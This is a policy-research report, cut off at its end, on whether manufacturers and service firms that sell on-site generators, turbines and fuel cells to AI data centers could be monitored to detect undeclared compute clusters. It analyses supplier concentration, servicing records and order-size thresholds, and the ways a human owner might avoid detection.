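Published counts of the companies that sell generators to AI data centers range from five to 22. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues at SemiAnalysis found 12 suppliers that had each won more than 400 MW of orders from US data centers. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, counted 22 manufacturers with off-grid orders of several hundred megawatts. Yet in mid-2026, Thomas found that five manufacturers accounted for 94% of the permitted or installed capacity for which Cleanview could identify the equipment.

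### How both counts can be right

SemiAnalysis counts companies above a threshold, so a maker with 300 MW of orders counts as much as one with 9,000 MW, whereas Cleanview adds up megawatts. Suppose 17 of the 22 makers had 300 MW of orders each. Together they would have 5.1 GW, about 7% of the 75 GW of firm orders that SemiAnalysis tracks, and the other five makers would have the remaining 93%. A market with many sellers can therefore still be very concentrated. This split is hypothetical because SemiAnalysis gives the real shares only to paying customers.

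The growth from 12 makers to 22 may also be smaller than it looks. Pandey and colleagues used a threshold of 400 MW and counted only US orders. Holbrook and colleagues describe the new orders as "multi-hundred-MW" and do not limit them to the United States, so some of the ten additions may already have had orders of 200 or 300 MW in 2025.

A bigger problem is that Cleanview's 94% covers only the 27 GW or so, out of 90 GW planned, with identified equipment. The top five makers have 25.2 GW of that, which leaves about 1.6 GW for everyone else. But Thomas and Pandey's team report orders of 3.9 GW for just three other makers: 1.9 GW for Doosan Enerbility, 1.2 GW for the aircraft company Boom Supersonic and 0.8 GW for Wärtsilä. More than half of that capacity must be missing from Cleanview's tally, probably because no permit yet named the machines. Recent entrants are the most likely to be missing,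 so the top five's true share is probably below 94%.

A few enormous campuses also determine most of the ranking:

| Manufacturer | Capacity in Thomas's tally | Share | Main projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar | 8,829 MW | 33% | Joule, Utah (4 GW); Monarch, West Virginia (2 GW) |
| GE Vernova | 8,615 MW | 32% | Several, including xAI's Colossus and OpenAI's Abilene campus |
| Bloom Energy | 3,852 MW | 14% | Project Jupiter, New Mexico (2.45 GW) |
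| INNIO Jenbacher | 2,847 MW | 11% | Shackelford County, Texas (2.58 GW) |
| ProEnergy | 1,050 MW | 4% | Google's Goodnight campus, Texas; Colossus 2 |

Caterpillar's total includes 2.7 GW of turbines from its subsidiary Solar Turbines. The other 6.1 GW is piston engines, and Joule and Monarch account for nearly all of it. Together with Project Jupiter and Shackelford County, those two campuses make up about 11 GW, or 41% of all the capacity that Thomas could match to a maker. If one of the four developers had chosen a different engine, the ranking would look quite different. ("Permitted" is also a loose label here. Bloom's total is only that high if it includes Project Jupiter, which did not yet have its air permit.)

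So the market shares mainly reflect who supplies giant, publicly announced campuses. Someone who wants 50 MW for an undeclared cluster could buy it from the tenth- or twentieth-largest maker, and a monitor who watched only the top five would miss the order.

Bloom is the best check on the two firms' data because both published a figure for it. The figures nearly match, at 3.85 GW in Thomas's tally and 3.8 GW in SemiAnalysis's. But Bloom's fuel cells make up 14% of Thomas's total and only 5% of SemiAnalysis's, because SemiAnalysis tracks far more orders for other machines. Similarly, the 25 GW that Thomas traced to five makers equals only a third of SemiAnalysis's 75 GW. Those makers have surely won more orders than Thomas could trace, but no public data shows how much of the other 50 GW is theirs.

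SemiAnalysis sells subscribers a model that tracks the capacity, orders, deliveries and availability of more than 30 manufacturers each quarter, and Cleanview sells access to its project tracker. Both firms therefore have an interest in making their markets look important and hard to follow without help, and outsiders cannot check most of the underlying data. But since SemiAnalysis already tracks more than 30 manufacturers, a monitor could probably do so too.

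### Who counts as the maker

A list of makers also depends on which company is credited with each machine. Thomas attributes all 20 turbines at Google's Goodnight campus to GE Vernova in one passage, but elsewhere reports that the campus's permits list 13 from ProEnergy and seven from Dynamis Power Solutions. Both can be accurate, because ProEnergy and Dynamis package turbines around engines that GE designed.

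Small engines can also reach data centers through intermediaries. Meta's 813 gensets in El Paso come from Enchanted Rock, but Thomas thinks Generac, better known for household backup generators, almost certainly builds them. Most of INNIO's data-center engines go to VoltaGrid, a power service company, before they reach any campus.

A monitor has to choose which level of the supply chain to collect records from. The engine's original manufacturer knows how many it built, and the packager knows how many became generators, but only the last seller in the chain can be relied on to know the site. Monitoring the manufacturers means watching fewer companies, but their records may identify packagers and resellers instead of clusters.

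### Engine makers

High-speed engines are the hardest type to cover. Pandey and colleagues name Jenbacher, Caterpillar, Cummins and Rolls-Royce's subsidiary MTU as the prominent makers, and add that there are many others. Any company that makes diesel engines for backup generators already has the foundry suppliers, assembly line and dealers it would need for a gas version. It would mainly have to change the fuel and ignition systems.

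Companies that sell small generators can also win large orders. According to Holbrook and colleagues, Anthropic and Meta have each signed deals for 300 to 500 MW with Enchanted Rock. At half a megawatt per generator, even 300 MW requires 600 generators. If such a company can supply a large AI developer, a monitor cannot safely ignore the makers of small generators.

Medium-speed engines have far fewer makers. Pandey and colleagues list three main ones: Wärtsilä, Bergen Engines of Norway and Everllence of Germany, formerly MAN Energy Solutions. INNIO also sells a medium-speed model. These companies have data-center business. The developer Nexus has applied for a permit to run 30 Everllence engines of 20.4 MW each, and Bergen was to supply about 400 MW to a Nebius site in New Jersey before Nebius switched to fuel cells. South Korean and Chinese companies also build engines of this size, mostly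 for ships, but there are still few enough makers worldwide for a monitor to cover them all.

### Turbine makers and the newcomers

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi dominate the markets for both heavy-duty and aeroderivative turbines. The main sellers of industrial turbines also include Solar Turbines and Everllence. A buyer who chooses a dozen 35 MW turbines instead of one 400 MW turbine will therefore often buy from the same companies, and a monitor with access to their order books would see the smaller orders too.

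The shortage has brought new companies into the market. ProEnergy overhauls engines from old Boeing 747s and turns each into a 50 MW generator. Dynamis and FTAI Power also sell turbines to data centers. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet, made its first sale of a power product in December 2025, when the data-center developer Crusoe ordered 29 turbines of 42 MW each for $1.25 billion. Boom expects to deliver the first turbines in 2027 and wants to build 4 GW a year by 2030.

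These entrants make the list longer but not much harder to watch, because each has few customers. Thomas and Pandey's team name only one large buyer for Boom, which is Crusoe. ProEnergy is harder to track because it gets its engines from the aviation market, so turbine manufacturers' records of new sales would not reveal its output. A monitor would have to add ProEnergy itself to the list.

### Bloom Energy's hold on fuel cells

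For fuel cells, a monitor would have to watch almost no company except Bloom, which has about 99% of the fuel-cell orders in the SemiAnalysis tracker. Bloom has 3.8 GW of orders, while its nearest rival, FuelCell Energy, has 0.03 GW.

Bloom is growing fast. Moadel (2026), in *Bloom Energy Climbs 7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX Taps It*, reported that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $1.24 billion, 138% more than a year earlier. Bill Thayer, a senior vice president at Bloom, expected the company to make 4 to 5 GW a year by the end of 2027, double its current rate, according to TechCrunch as cited by Сизов (2026), in *SpaceX хоче забезпечити центр обробки даних Starmind "брудною" енергією*. This implies that Bloom's factory capacity is now over 2 GW a year, up from the 1 GW that Thomas gave.

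Most of that output goes to a handful of customers. Oracle has an agreement for up to 2.8 GW, including all 2.45 GW planned for Project Jupiter, where Cleanview lists Bloom as the sole power provider. The utility American Electric Power (AEP) signed a supply agreement for 1 GW. In November 2026, the Japanese technology company NTT DATA agreed to install 900 MW at several data centers around the world, with shipments starting in 2027. *NTT DATA Announces Agreement With Bloom Energy For 900 MW*, the company's announcement published by Power Online, calls this Bloom's largest international project so far.

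These contracts show that Bloom's delivery addresses would be more useful to a monitor than its customers' names. The sites in the NTT DATA agreement are not public, but Bloom has to know each address before it can ship anything. It may not know who will use the computers, since NTT DATA runs data centers for other companies. AEP is a step further removed from the users. At Hilliard, Ohio, its local utility is responsible for a 73 MW Bloom plant that serves an Amazon data center, so a list of Bloom's buyers would show a power company instead of Amazon.

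The largest plan became public through a permit application. SpaceX wants to install 4.3 GW of Bloom fuel cells at a planned data center near its Starbase launch site. *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells to Power Planned Starbase* (Walton, 2026) puts the project at $24 billion. SpaceX filed the application with the Texas environmental regulator on November 13, 2026, according to *马斯克想把AI送上太空，却先在地球上打起了环保“算盘* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting. Bloomberg broke the story on November 30. The application mentions more than 13,000 fuel cells, which fits Bloom's standard 325-kilowatt generator, since 4.3 GW would take about 13,230 of them.

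Moadel points out that the filing is a permit application, not a signed contract, and that the terms remain undisclosed. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Permit Details Planned 4.3-Gigawatt Bloom Energy Fuel-Cell Installation in Texas* (2026) adds that the filing does not establish that fuel cells would supply all of the site's electricity. If the order goes through, it will exceed all the Bloom orders in either tracker and take roughly two years of Bloom's current production. Bloom would notice a buyer on that scale, whatever name was on the contract.

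Relying on one company is risky because its position may not last. Bloom's success gives others a reason to enter the market, and several companies outside the United States already make solid-oxide fuel cells.

### Makers outside the United States

The five-maker tally and the December 2025 count of 12 suppliers cover only US data centers, though they include foreign manufacturers that sell there. The companies already named have their main operations in the United States, Austria, Finland, Norway, Germany, Japan and South Korea. A monitor would need either an agreement with each of those governments or voluntary cooperation from the companies. Most of these countries already work together on export controls for military and advanced technology, so such an arrangement is at least conceivable.

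China is the major omission. Weichai Power, one of the world's biggest engine manufacturers, makes gas generators. So does Jichai, a subsidiary of the state oil company CNPC that has long supplied oil and gas fields. China's shipbuilding industry makes medium-speed engines. Weichai also makes solid-oxide fuel cells, using technology from the British company Ceres Power, as does the ceramics company Chaozhou Three-Circle. None of these firms has Bloom's record of supplying large data centers, but a 50 MW cluster in China would not need Bloom or Caterpillar, and its purchase of power equipment would not appear in any count that SemiAnalysis or Cleanview has published.

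For engines, then, the number of governments that cooperate matters more than the number of companies. Adding ten American or European makers to a reporting system means more paperwork, but if the system leaves out even one country with a complete engine industry, buyers can avoid it by buying engines there, however thorough the reporting is elsewhere.

### Parts that only a few companies make

If there are too many generator makers to watch, a monitor could instead watch the suppliers of a part that fewer companies make, such as turbine blades and vanes. Pandey and colleagues report that four firms dominate Western production of these parts: Precision Castparts, Howmet Aerospace, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters. A new turbine company would probably have to buy from one of them or spend years learning to cast its own blades.

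The blade makers could tell a monitor roughly how many turbines a manufacturer is able to build. If a turbine maker reported 100 sales but had bought blades for 130 machines, the monitor would have a reason to ask about the other 30. This is a useful check on dishonest or careless reporting, but a rough one, because the same four firms also supply civilian and military jet engines, and turbine owners need replacement blades. A casting company also has no reason to know where the finished turbine will go. The figures cover only Western production, and China and Russia cast their own blades.

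Engines have no comparable part to watch. Pandey and colleagues note that only the hottest components, in the pistons, combustion chambers and turbochargers, still need nickel and cobalt alloys. Turbochargers are probably the most specialized of these, but ships, locomotives and backup diesels use them too. Watching parts therefore works best for turbines, which already have few manufacturers, and adds little for high-speed engines, where a monitor would need it most.

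Bloom makes its own fuel cells and discloses little about their materials beyond the use of ceramics. It claims that it has no critical dependence on minerals from China. A monitor would gain little from also watching Bloom's suppliers, because Bloom's own records would be more complete.

### Electrical equipment the plant still needs

Every on-site plant also needs supporting equipment, called balance of plant, such as switchgear, transformers and "e-houses", which are prefabricated rooms for electrical gear. Holbrook and colleagues think the bottleneck is shifting from generators to this equipment. A data center needs much of it whether its power comes from the grid or from engines.

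A compact off-grid site, however, can do without large power transformers, which are useful for a monitor to track because they are heavy, mostly built to order and slow to arrive. A large grid-connected data center usually takes electricity from a transmission line at more than 100,000 volts and uses these transformers to lower the voltage. Gensets and small turbines typically generate at about 14,000 volts or less, so a compact site powered by them has no high voltage to step down. It still needs many smaller transformers between the generators and the computers, but factories, hospitals and office blocks buy those too.

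Holbrook and colleagues say that some on-site plants still use high-voltage equipment, depending on their size and design, because a campus that spreads several gigawatts over a wide area loses too much energy at lower voltages. A developer who expects to connect to the grid later will also need large transformers. An owner is most likely to avoid large transformers if the site is tens of megawatts and there are no plans to connect it to the grid, and an undeclared cluster could plausibly fit that description.

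Bloom claims that its fuel cells can remove more of this equipment. Fuel cells produce direct current and computer chips run on it, but power normally travels between them as alternating current. Inverters convert it at the plant, and rectifiers convert it back at the computers. Bloom advertises that its fuel cells can supply 800-volt direct current, which Nvidia has chosen for future racks of chips. That would eliminate the inverters, the rectifiers and some transformers. If the design works on a large scale, a monitor will see fewer orders for ordinary electrical equipment. But at the end of 2025, no fuel-cell plant on the scale of a large AI campus was operating.

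Fuel cells may also require an unusual purchase of supercapacitors, devices that store a small amount of energy and release it almost instantly. Holbrook and colleagues found that Bloom's systems rely on them to handle the rapid changes in an AI cluster's demand. Bloom claims, according to Pandey and colleagues, that its systems need no additional equipment for this. Both can be true if Bloom includes the supercapacitors in its package. From conversations with suppliers, Holbrook's team estimates that every three megawatts of fuel cells need about two megawatts of supercapacitors. At that ratio, Project Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW, while the largest existing supercapacitor installation has 58 MW. An order that size would stand out even if Bloom's own sales were secret.

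For engines and turbines, the closest equivalents are flywheels and synchronous condensers, heavy spinning machines that steady the voltage and frequency of an isolated power system. VoltaGrid combines its engines with synchronous condensers, and Bergen has sold engines with flywheels from a sister company. Synchronous condensers are usually bought by grid operators and utilities, so a monitor would have reason to ask why a private company bought several for a site with no grid connection. The company could use batteries instead, which many other customers buy.

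### What servicing would reveal

A generator that runs day and night needs regular maintenance, so the buyer keeps dealing with suppliers after delivery. How much a monitor could learn from these dealings depends on who does the maintenance and how soon it is due.

Gas engines need frequent routine servicing, but little of it requires the manufacturer's help. Pandey and colleagues calculate that 500 engines, each needing a minor service every 2,000 hours, would require more than 2,000 services a year, or almost 40 a week. A site of that size would employ its own mechanics. Many sellers supply consumables such as oil, filters and spark plugs, although the site would need large quantities.

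The bigger maintenance jobs are years apart. Caterpillar gives 20,000 running hours as an example for a top-end overhaul, which covers the cylinder heads and other upper parts of the engine, and 80,000 hours for a major overhaul. Jenbacher engines can need major work at 60,000 or 80,000 hours. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that an engine running 8,000 hours a year would need the top-end overhaul after about two and a half years and the major one after seven and a half to ten.

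From an order for hundreds of sets of cylinder heads, a monitor could infer that somebody has been running a large fleet of engines almost continuously. That is better evidence of a data center than the original engine purchase, because backup generators rarely run for 20,000 hours. But the order would come two and a half years after the cluster started up, and by then the owner might have finished the training run that the agreement was meant to prevent. Overhaul orders are therefore more useful for finding clusters that a monitor has missed than for warning of new ones.

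Turbines tie the owner more closely to a specialist workshop. For a major service, some vendors offer to swap the turbine's core for a replacement to keep downtime short. The vendor must then deliver a core to the site and collect the old one, whose wear shows how hard it has been running. Few companies can do this work, and general mechanics can't easily replace them. A monitor who missed the original sale, perhaps because the turbine was second-hand, would have another chance to learn the site's location.

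Bloom knows the most about its customers after the sale. It does most of the installation, operation and maintenance itself, with staff it hires and trains. Its ten-year agreement with Nebius is worth up to $2.6 billion in service fees. Replacing worn-out stacks makes up about 65% of the service cost. A 300 MW plant contains about 300,000 stacks, each of which lasts five to six years, so over the long run it needs 50,000 to 60,000 new ones a year. No other company makes them in such quantities, so an owner could hardly keep a plant running without Bloom knowing, even if it could hide the plant from the public for a while.

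INNIO, Caterpillar, GE Vernova and other manufacturers also offer remote monitoring, in which sensors report a machine's output, running hours and faults to engineers elsewhere. Holbrook and colleagues list it among the needs of a permanent off-grid plant. If the maker receives this data, a monitor could use it to identify a hundred engines at one location that hardly ever stop, which is close to the flat load that distinguishes AI clusters from most other customers. The data would arrive within days of startup, years before an overhaul.

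But an owner who wants secrecy can keep the data on site, though they might lose some technical support or warranty coverage. A large plant can run its own control room, and a maker may have to accept this from military customers or from oil fields with poor communications. Disconnected machines would arouse suspicion only if disconnection were rare, and nobody has published figures on how rare it is. The data would be much more useful if a rule required remote reporting for every large fleet of generators, because failing to report would then be a violation.

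All of these ties are weakest for high-speed engines. Many mechanics can service them, and Holbrook and colleagues note that Enchanted Rock's truck-derived engines are simpler to install and maintain than a turbine plant. An owner could also delay the first overhaul by buying extra engines at the start and spreading the running hours across them. The extra engines would look like the spare capacity that almost every off-grid data center needs.

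## How large an order must be to stand out

A monitor with access to every maker's order book would still have to decide which of thousands of sales a year to question. Whether a cluster's purchase stands out depends on how many machines the cluster needs and how often other customers buy that many.

### From chips to machines

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s need 130 MW, or 1.3 kW per chip, including the chip's share of its server. Multiplying by 1.3 to cover cooling and electrical losses is a reasonable assumption, though the real figure varies with the climate and the design. Adding another 10% for spare generators brings the generating capacity needed to about 1.86 kW per H100. The number of machines to order is the cluster's total divided by the output of one machine, rounded up.

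| | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1 GW of IT capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers alone | 13 MW | 130 MW | 1,000 MW |
| With cooling and losses | 16.9 MW | 169 MW | 1,300 MW |
| With 10% overbuild | 18.6 MW | 186 MW | 1,430 MW |
| Gas engines of 4.5 MW | 5 | 42 | 318 |
| Turbines of 30 MW | 1 | 7 | 48 |
| Fuel-cell units of 325 kW | 58 | 572 | 4,400 |

The largest of these clusters would hold about 770,000 H100s. The smallest would run on five engines, four of which could carry the load if one failed. A single turbine would also be enough, but a careful owner would buy a second as a spare and have 60 MW of turbines for a 17 MW load. Engines therefore suit a small cluster better.

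Scher and Thiergart think distributed training might require monitors to cover sites with as few as 5,000 chips. A site of that size needs about 9 MW, which three engines could supply.

### How much spare capacity a site needs

The 10% allowance comes from *Build More, Wait Less*, an analysis by Nevokshonoff at the energy research firm Enverus. It estimates that a plant made up of engines, fuel cells or smaller turbines needs about 1.1 times the capacity of the load it serves, while a plant with very large turbines needs about 1.5 times because losing one turbine removes so much of the supply. For 1 GW of IT capacity, that means 1,430 MW of small machines or 1,950 MW of large turbines. Choosing small machines therefore reduces the total capacity purchased by about a quarter and divides it into more pieces.

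Many real plants have more than 10% spare capacity. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, a site with a 200 MW load installs nine 30 MW turbines. Seven run, the eighth starts if one fails, and the ninth allows for maintenance, so the site has 35% more capacity than its load. Meta's Socrates South plant in Ohio has 306 MW of machines for the same load, or 53% extra. Its builder, Williams, mixed turbines and engines of four different models, apparently because it took whatever could arrive in time.

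An owner who only wants to train models can manage with fewer spare generators, because a training run can restart from a saved copy after a power failure. Pandey and colleagues point out that the early clusters in Memphis and Abilene could do without spares for that reason. Without spares, 100,000 H100s would need 38 engines instead of 42.

### Newer chips shrink the order

Chip efficiency matters far more than the number of spares. If computing per watt improves 1.6-fold each year, the trend that Scher and Thiergart cite, matching 100,000 H100s takes 17 engines with chips two years newer and seven with chips four years newer. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, so if the trend has held, chips on sale now would need about seven engines to match 100,000 H100s and one to match 10,000.

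The 1 GW cluster still needs 318 engines, because its size is fixed in watts, but it would do the work of about five million H100s. A rule based on generator orders therefore remains a good way to find big power users. Hidden clusters may also lag behind the trend in efficiency, since their owners might have to rely on older chips, bought before an agreement or smuggled later, which need more engines for the same computing power.

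### A check against Stargate Frontier

The method can be tested on Stargate Frontier, the OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas, because its computers and engines are both on record. The calculation gives 2.0 GW of generators, or 445 engines, for 1.4 GW of IT capacity. Pandey and colleagues report 2.3 GW of generators and Thomas reports 2.58 GW, so the estimate is 13% and 22% too low, respectively.

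The first gap, between 1.4 GW and 2.3 GW, is a factor of about 1.64. Pandey and colleagues attribute a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 mainly to cooling, since a plant in Texas must be able to supply the site on the hottest day. Spare engines add another 10 to 17%, which accounts for the rest. The table's figures are therefore somewhat low for a hot place, but the allowance for spares is about right.

The number of engines is less clear. INNIO (2025) announced the order as 92 "power packs" of 25 MW each. Holbrook and colleagues report over 500 engines of 4.25 MW each. Six such engines make up a 25 MW pack, so 92 packs would hold about 550. Thomas counts 620 engines in ten blocks. Thomas's count may be higher because Thomas relies heavily on permits, which can cover more machines than a developer has ordered. Thomas also describes the 2.3 GW deal as covering Oracle's Texas data centers generally, including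 Frontier, so the order and the campus may not match exactly.

Another INNIO order has a similar problem. In February 2026, INNIO (2026) announced an order of 300 engines totaling 1.5 GW for VoltaGrid, which is also supplying Frontier. That averages 5 MW per engine, but Thomas lists the two models in the order at 4.5 and 3.3 MW. By those ratings, 300 engines could produce at most 1.35 GW.

Such discrepancies matter little to investors but would matter to a monitor. The two totals for Frontier differ by 280 MW, which is more than the capacity of the whole plant for 100,000 H100s. An owner with a declared campus of this size could order a few dozen extra engines and send them to an undeclared site without the order looking suspicious. To catch this, a monitor would have to count the engines at the declared campus and compare their serial numbers with the maker's records.

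### Orders as a share of factory output

A seller is more likely to remember an order that takes up a large part of its production. According to its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Analyst Call* (2026), INNIO plans to raise its capacity from 3.5 to 10 GW a year, first reaching 7 GW by expanding its Austrian site and then adding the rest through further growth in Wisconsin from 2028. The table compares the three clusters with these figures and with the output of Bloom Energy and Caterpillar's subsidiary Solar Turbines.

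| Maker and yearly output | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1 GW of IT capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| INNIO, 3.5 GW (2025) | 0.5% | 5% | 41% |
| INNIO, 7 GW (planned) | 0.3% | 3% | 20% |
| INNIO, 10 GW (planned for 2030) | 0.2% | 2% | 14% |
| Bloom, 2 GW (end of 2026) | 0.9% | 9% | 72% |
| Bloom, 4.5 GW (planned for end of 2027) | 0.4% | 4% | 32% |
| Solar Turbines, 0.6 GW (average for 2020–2024) | 3% | 31% | 238% |
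| Solar Turbines, 1.5 GW (planned for 2030) | 1% | 12% | 95% |

The last row assumes that Caterpillar's plan to raise turbine output 2.5-fold starts from the 0.6 GW average. Caterpillar's engine business is growing too. The company's total backlog almost doubled in a year to $78 billion, according to Owens (2026), *Caterpillar expands production of engines and turbines to meet data center demand*.

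An order to power the smallest cluster would be minor for any of these companies, and even more so after they expand. An order for the largest would take up a big share of a year's work at all of them, even after expansion. Whether an order to power 100,000 H100s stands out depends on the machine. Solar Turbines could hardly overlook it, because it would be almost a third of the company's usual output, but at INNIO the buyer would be one medium-sized customer among many.

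What counts as a large order for INNIO has also changed. According to Manufacturing Dive, its new orders from data centers rose from $27 million in 2023 to $2.3 billion in 2025. On the July call, INNIO's head of data-center sales, Martin Widner, described 1.1 GW as a "common size". 24/7 Wall St.'s *INNIO Q3 2026* (2026) reports orders of 620 and 450 MW in the next quarter. 186 MW is modest by comparison. As more AI power plants are openly announced, a hidden one stands out less.

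Even so, INNIO knows its large customers individually. Its five largest customers accounted for about 39% of revenue in early 2026, according to Energy Connects' *Power Equipment Firm Innio Rises 23% After $2.43 Billion IPO*. INNIO is sold out through 2027, so new customers usually have to reserve production years ahead and make a down payment, which they lose if they withdraw. Widner told analysts that customers cannot trade these reservations and that each is tied to a single project. If INNIO enforces this rule, its records link most of its future engines to named projects, which is the information a monitor would want.

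Orders from intermediaries weaken that link. The generator company Rehlko has secured 1.25 GW of engine capacity from INNIO over three years, for data centers and other projects in several markets. The plant for 100,000 H100s would use 15% of that capacity, and only Rehlko would know where those engines went.

### Dividing an order among several makers

Suppose the owner of the 100,000-chip cluster buys equal shares from five makers. Each maker sells about 37 MW, or nine engines, which is around 1% of INNIO's 2025 capacity. For the 1 GW cluster, each would sell 286 MW, or 64 engines, which is 8% of INNIO's capacity and a larger share of most other makers' capacity. Splitting the order therefore hides the 100,000-chip cluster fairly well, but it only makes the 1 GW cluster less conspicuous.

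A mixed plant is harder to maintain, because every extra model needs its own spare parts and trained mechanics. Socrates South shows that one can still be built, and that buying whatever is available is a normal excuse for doing so. Different models can also come from the same seller. Of the plant's 30 machines, 27 came from Caterpillar or Solar Turbines, and the other three from Siemens.

### Who else buys these machines

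Before the AI boom, the market for large gas engines was small. The best public evidence is the *43rd Power Generation Order Survey* (2020) by the trade magazine Diesel & Gas Turbine Worldwide. Manufacturers reported 2019 orders for 27,891 engines of at least 0.5 MW, of which only 2,709 ran on natural gas. Most of the rest were diesels, the usual choice for backup power. The split was nearly the same in 2014, with about 90% diesel and 9% gas, according to Power Progress. A monitor who ignored diesels would therefore have about a tenth as many machines to consider.

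Counting only engines of similar size leaves even fewer comparable orders. The survey recorded orders for 298 engines of 3.5 to 5 MW worldwide, a class that includes the Jenbacher engines at Frontier. Of these, 192 burned gas, and 30, counting all fuels, went to North America. The 42 engines needed for 100,000 H100s would have exceeded the North American total, and the 318 needed for 1 GW would have exceeded the world total. Customers ordered 73 turbines of 20 to 60 MW, 13 of them for North America. A 1 GW cluster needs 48, more than the North American total and about two-thirds of the world total.

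These counts are incomplete because makers took part voluntarily, and the list of participants does not include Wärtsilä. Some of the megawatt totals also look wrong, since they imply engines too large for their size class, so the number of machines is more reliable. Still, other years look similar. Diesel & Gas Turbine Worldwide's *2017 Power Generation Order Survey* (2017) found 25,387 engines and 581 turbines of all sizes, compared with 462 turbines in 2019.

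A monitor probably could not rely on voluntary reporting and would need a legal right to the data. The magazine could not publish the survey in 2019 because key manufacturers declined to take part. One said it lacked the staff, and another withdrew after hearing that the first would not participate.

Ordinary demand has grown since then. INNIO has more than 15 GW of orders and reservations, about 64% of it for data centers. The other 5.4 GW is for utilities, factories, cities and companies that compress natural gas. On the July call, INNIO's managers also mentioned power auctions in Brazil, Argentina and Germany. Many of the company's engines have gone to much smaller sites. It has delivered more than 48,000 engines, according to a catalogue of heat and power equipment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL). With 44 GW installed at the end of 2025, the average is probably around 1 MW per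 engine. A hospital or a food factory may need only one or two engines.

Some ordinary orders are large enough to be mistaken for an AI cluster's. INNIO is supplying engines for a 104 MW plant at the city-owned utility in Greenville, Texas, enough to power about 56,000 H100s (INNIO, 2025). In Germany, INNIO and the utility KMW are building a 54 MW plant from twelve modules to meet peak demand on the grid, and part of it will also back up a nearby data center (INNIO, 2025). An order like that is hard to classify from the customer's name alone. So is the 450 MW order in INNIO's latest quarter, because the buyer, Liberty Energy, is an oilfield services company that now also develops power for data centers.

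A monitor should compare a turbine order with other orders for the same kind of machine, rather than with total demand. Siemens Energy expects the world to install 110 to 120 GW of gas turbines a year, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). The 1 GW cluster is about 1% of that, but most of this capacity is in very large turbines for utilities. In the 2019 survey, machines of 180 MW and above made up nearly three quarters of the capacity but fewer than a tenth of the units.

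### How many false alarms a threshold would produce

The simplest rule would flag every order above a certain size. The 2019 survey recorded 192 gas engines in the 3.5 to 5 MW class. Even if all of them had been 5 MW models, they would have totaled 960 MW, so a 20 MW threshold would have caught at most 48 orders from ordinary buyers, and a 200 MW threshold at most four. INNIO's 5.4 GW of ordinary business in 2026 gives higher limits of 270 and 27, spread over several years of deliveries.

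The true numbers must be much lower, because many customers buy only a few megawatts. No public source gives the distribution of order sizes, so the example below is hypothetical. Its total of about 5 GW matches a rough estimate for all gas engines in the 2019 survey, based on the midpoint of each size class.

| Hypothetical ordinary buyers in one year | Number | Average order | Flagged at 20 MW | Flagged at 200 MW |
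|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, greenhouses, small factories | 900 | 3 MW | 0 | 0 |
| Larger factories, oilfields | 80 | 10 MW | 0 | 0 |
| Mines, city utilities | 18 | 60 MW | 18 | 0 |
| Large utilities | 2 | 250 MW | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5 MW | 20 | 2 |

If the operator of an undeclared cluster of 100,000 H100s also bought its 42 engines, totaling 189 MW, a 20 MW rule would flag 21 buyers, including that operator. A 200 MW rule would flag two buyers and miss the operator. The lower threshold would require 18 more inquiries a year into ordinary buyers, but most would be short, since a city utility can easily show what it built. Even if ordinary demand had tripled since 2019, a small team could manage the resulting 60 inquiries a year.

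The cluster of 10,000 H100s is right at the lower threshold. An order of five engines totals 22.5 MW and would trigger the rule, but an order of four engines with no spare, or of 58 fuel-cell units, would not. Lowering the threshold to 10 MW would catch both of these smaller orders but add perhaps 40 false alarms, and newer chips would soon bring an equivalent cluster below 10 MW too.

Declared data centers would trigger far more alerts than hospitals or mines. The roughly 20 GW ordered for AI sites in the second quarter of 2026 could make up as many as 100 orders of 200 MW. Under an agreement, owners would have reported these sites, so the monitor would match each order to a declared site and follow up on the rest. Today there is no list of declared sites, and an unexplained order for 40 engines would look like another AI project.

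A monitor could also ask what the machines are for. Many manufacturers already record this for the trade survey, which divides orders into standby, peak and continuous use. About 94% of INNIO's data-center business is for main power instead of backup, whereas the German plant is meant for peak use. A buyer could lie, but the lie might later be exposed if the machines need overhauls sooner than the stated use would require.

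Any fixed threshold gives buyers a reason to keep each order just below it. The owner of the 1 GW cluster would need eight purchases to keep every order under 200 MW. Keeping every order under 20 MW would take 72 purchases, or more than three from each of the 22 manufacturers that SemiAnalysis counts. In the hypothetical market, those 72 purchases would nearly double the number of medium-sized orders, so the makers' combined figures would show a jump even if no single seller noticed anything. The 100,000-chip cluster needs only ten purchases to stay under 20 MW. Adding ten orders to 80 is an increase of about 12%, which is smaller than the 17% fall in the trade survey's count of engines between 2015 and 2016, which happened for ordinary commercial reasons. To find that cluster, a monitor would have to discover that the ten buyers were buying for the same owner.

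## Rented, second-hand and unrecorded generators

A cluster's owner can get power without ordering generators from a manufacturer. Another company can own the machines and sell the electricity, a broker can supply used ones, or a developer can transfer an order it no longer needs. A manufacturer sold each of these machines, so a record of the sale exists, but it may list a different customer and location.

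### Companies that sell electricity instead of machines

A power service company owns or leases generators, runs them at a data center and sells the electricity to the data center's operator under contract, so the operator never appears in the manufacturer's order book.

VoltaGrid, which buys most of INNIO's data-center engines, shows how large these fleets can be. Its engines for Oracle's Texas data centers and its February 2026 order total 3.8 GW, more than INNIO could build in 2025. A 186 MW plant, enough for 100,000 H100s, would need about 5% of that capacity. INNIO knows that VoltaGrid bought the engines and probably knows which project each batch was for, but it may not know if VoltaGrid later moves a few dozen of them.

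VoltaGrid has to know where the generators are and how much power they produce, because it sends mechanics to the site and meters the output for billing. The meter readings would also show the steady hour-to-hour load typical of an AI cluster, which a sales record cannot show. A power service company's records are therefore more useful to a monitor than an engine maker's. They may still not identify who uses the computers, because the customer could be a landlord.

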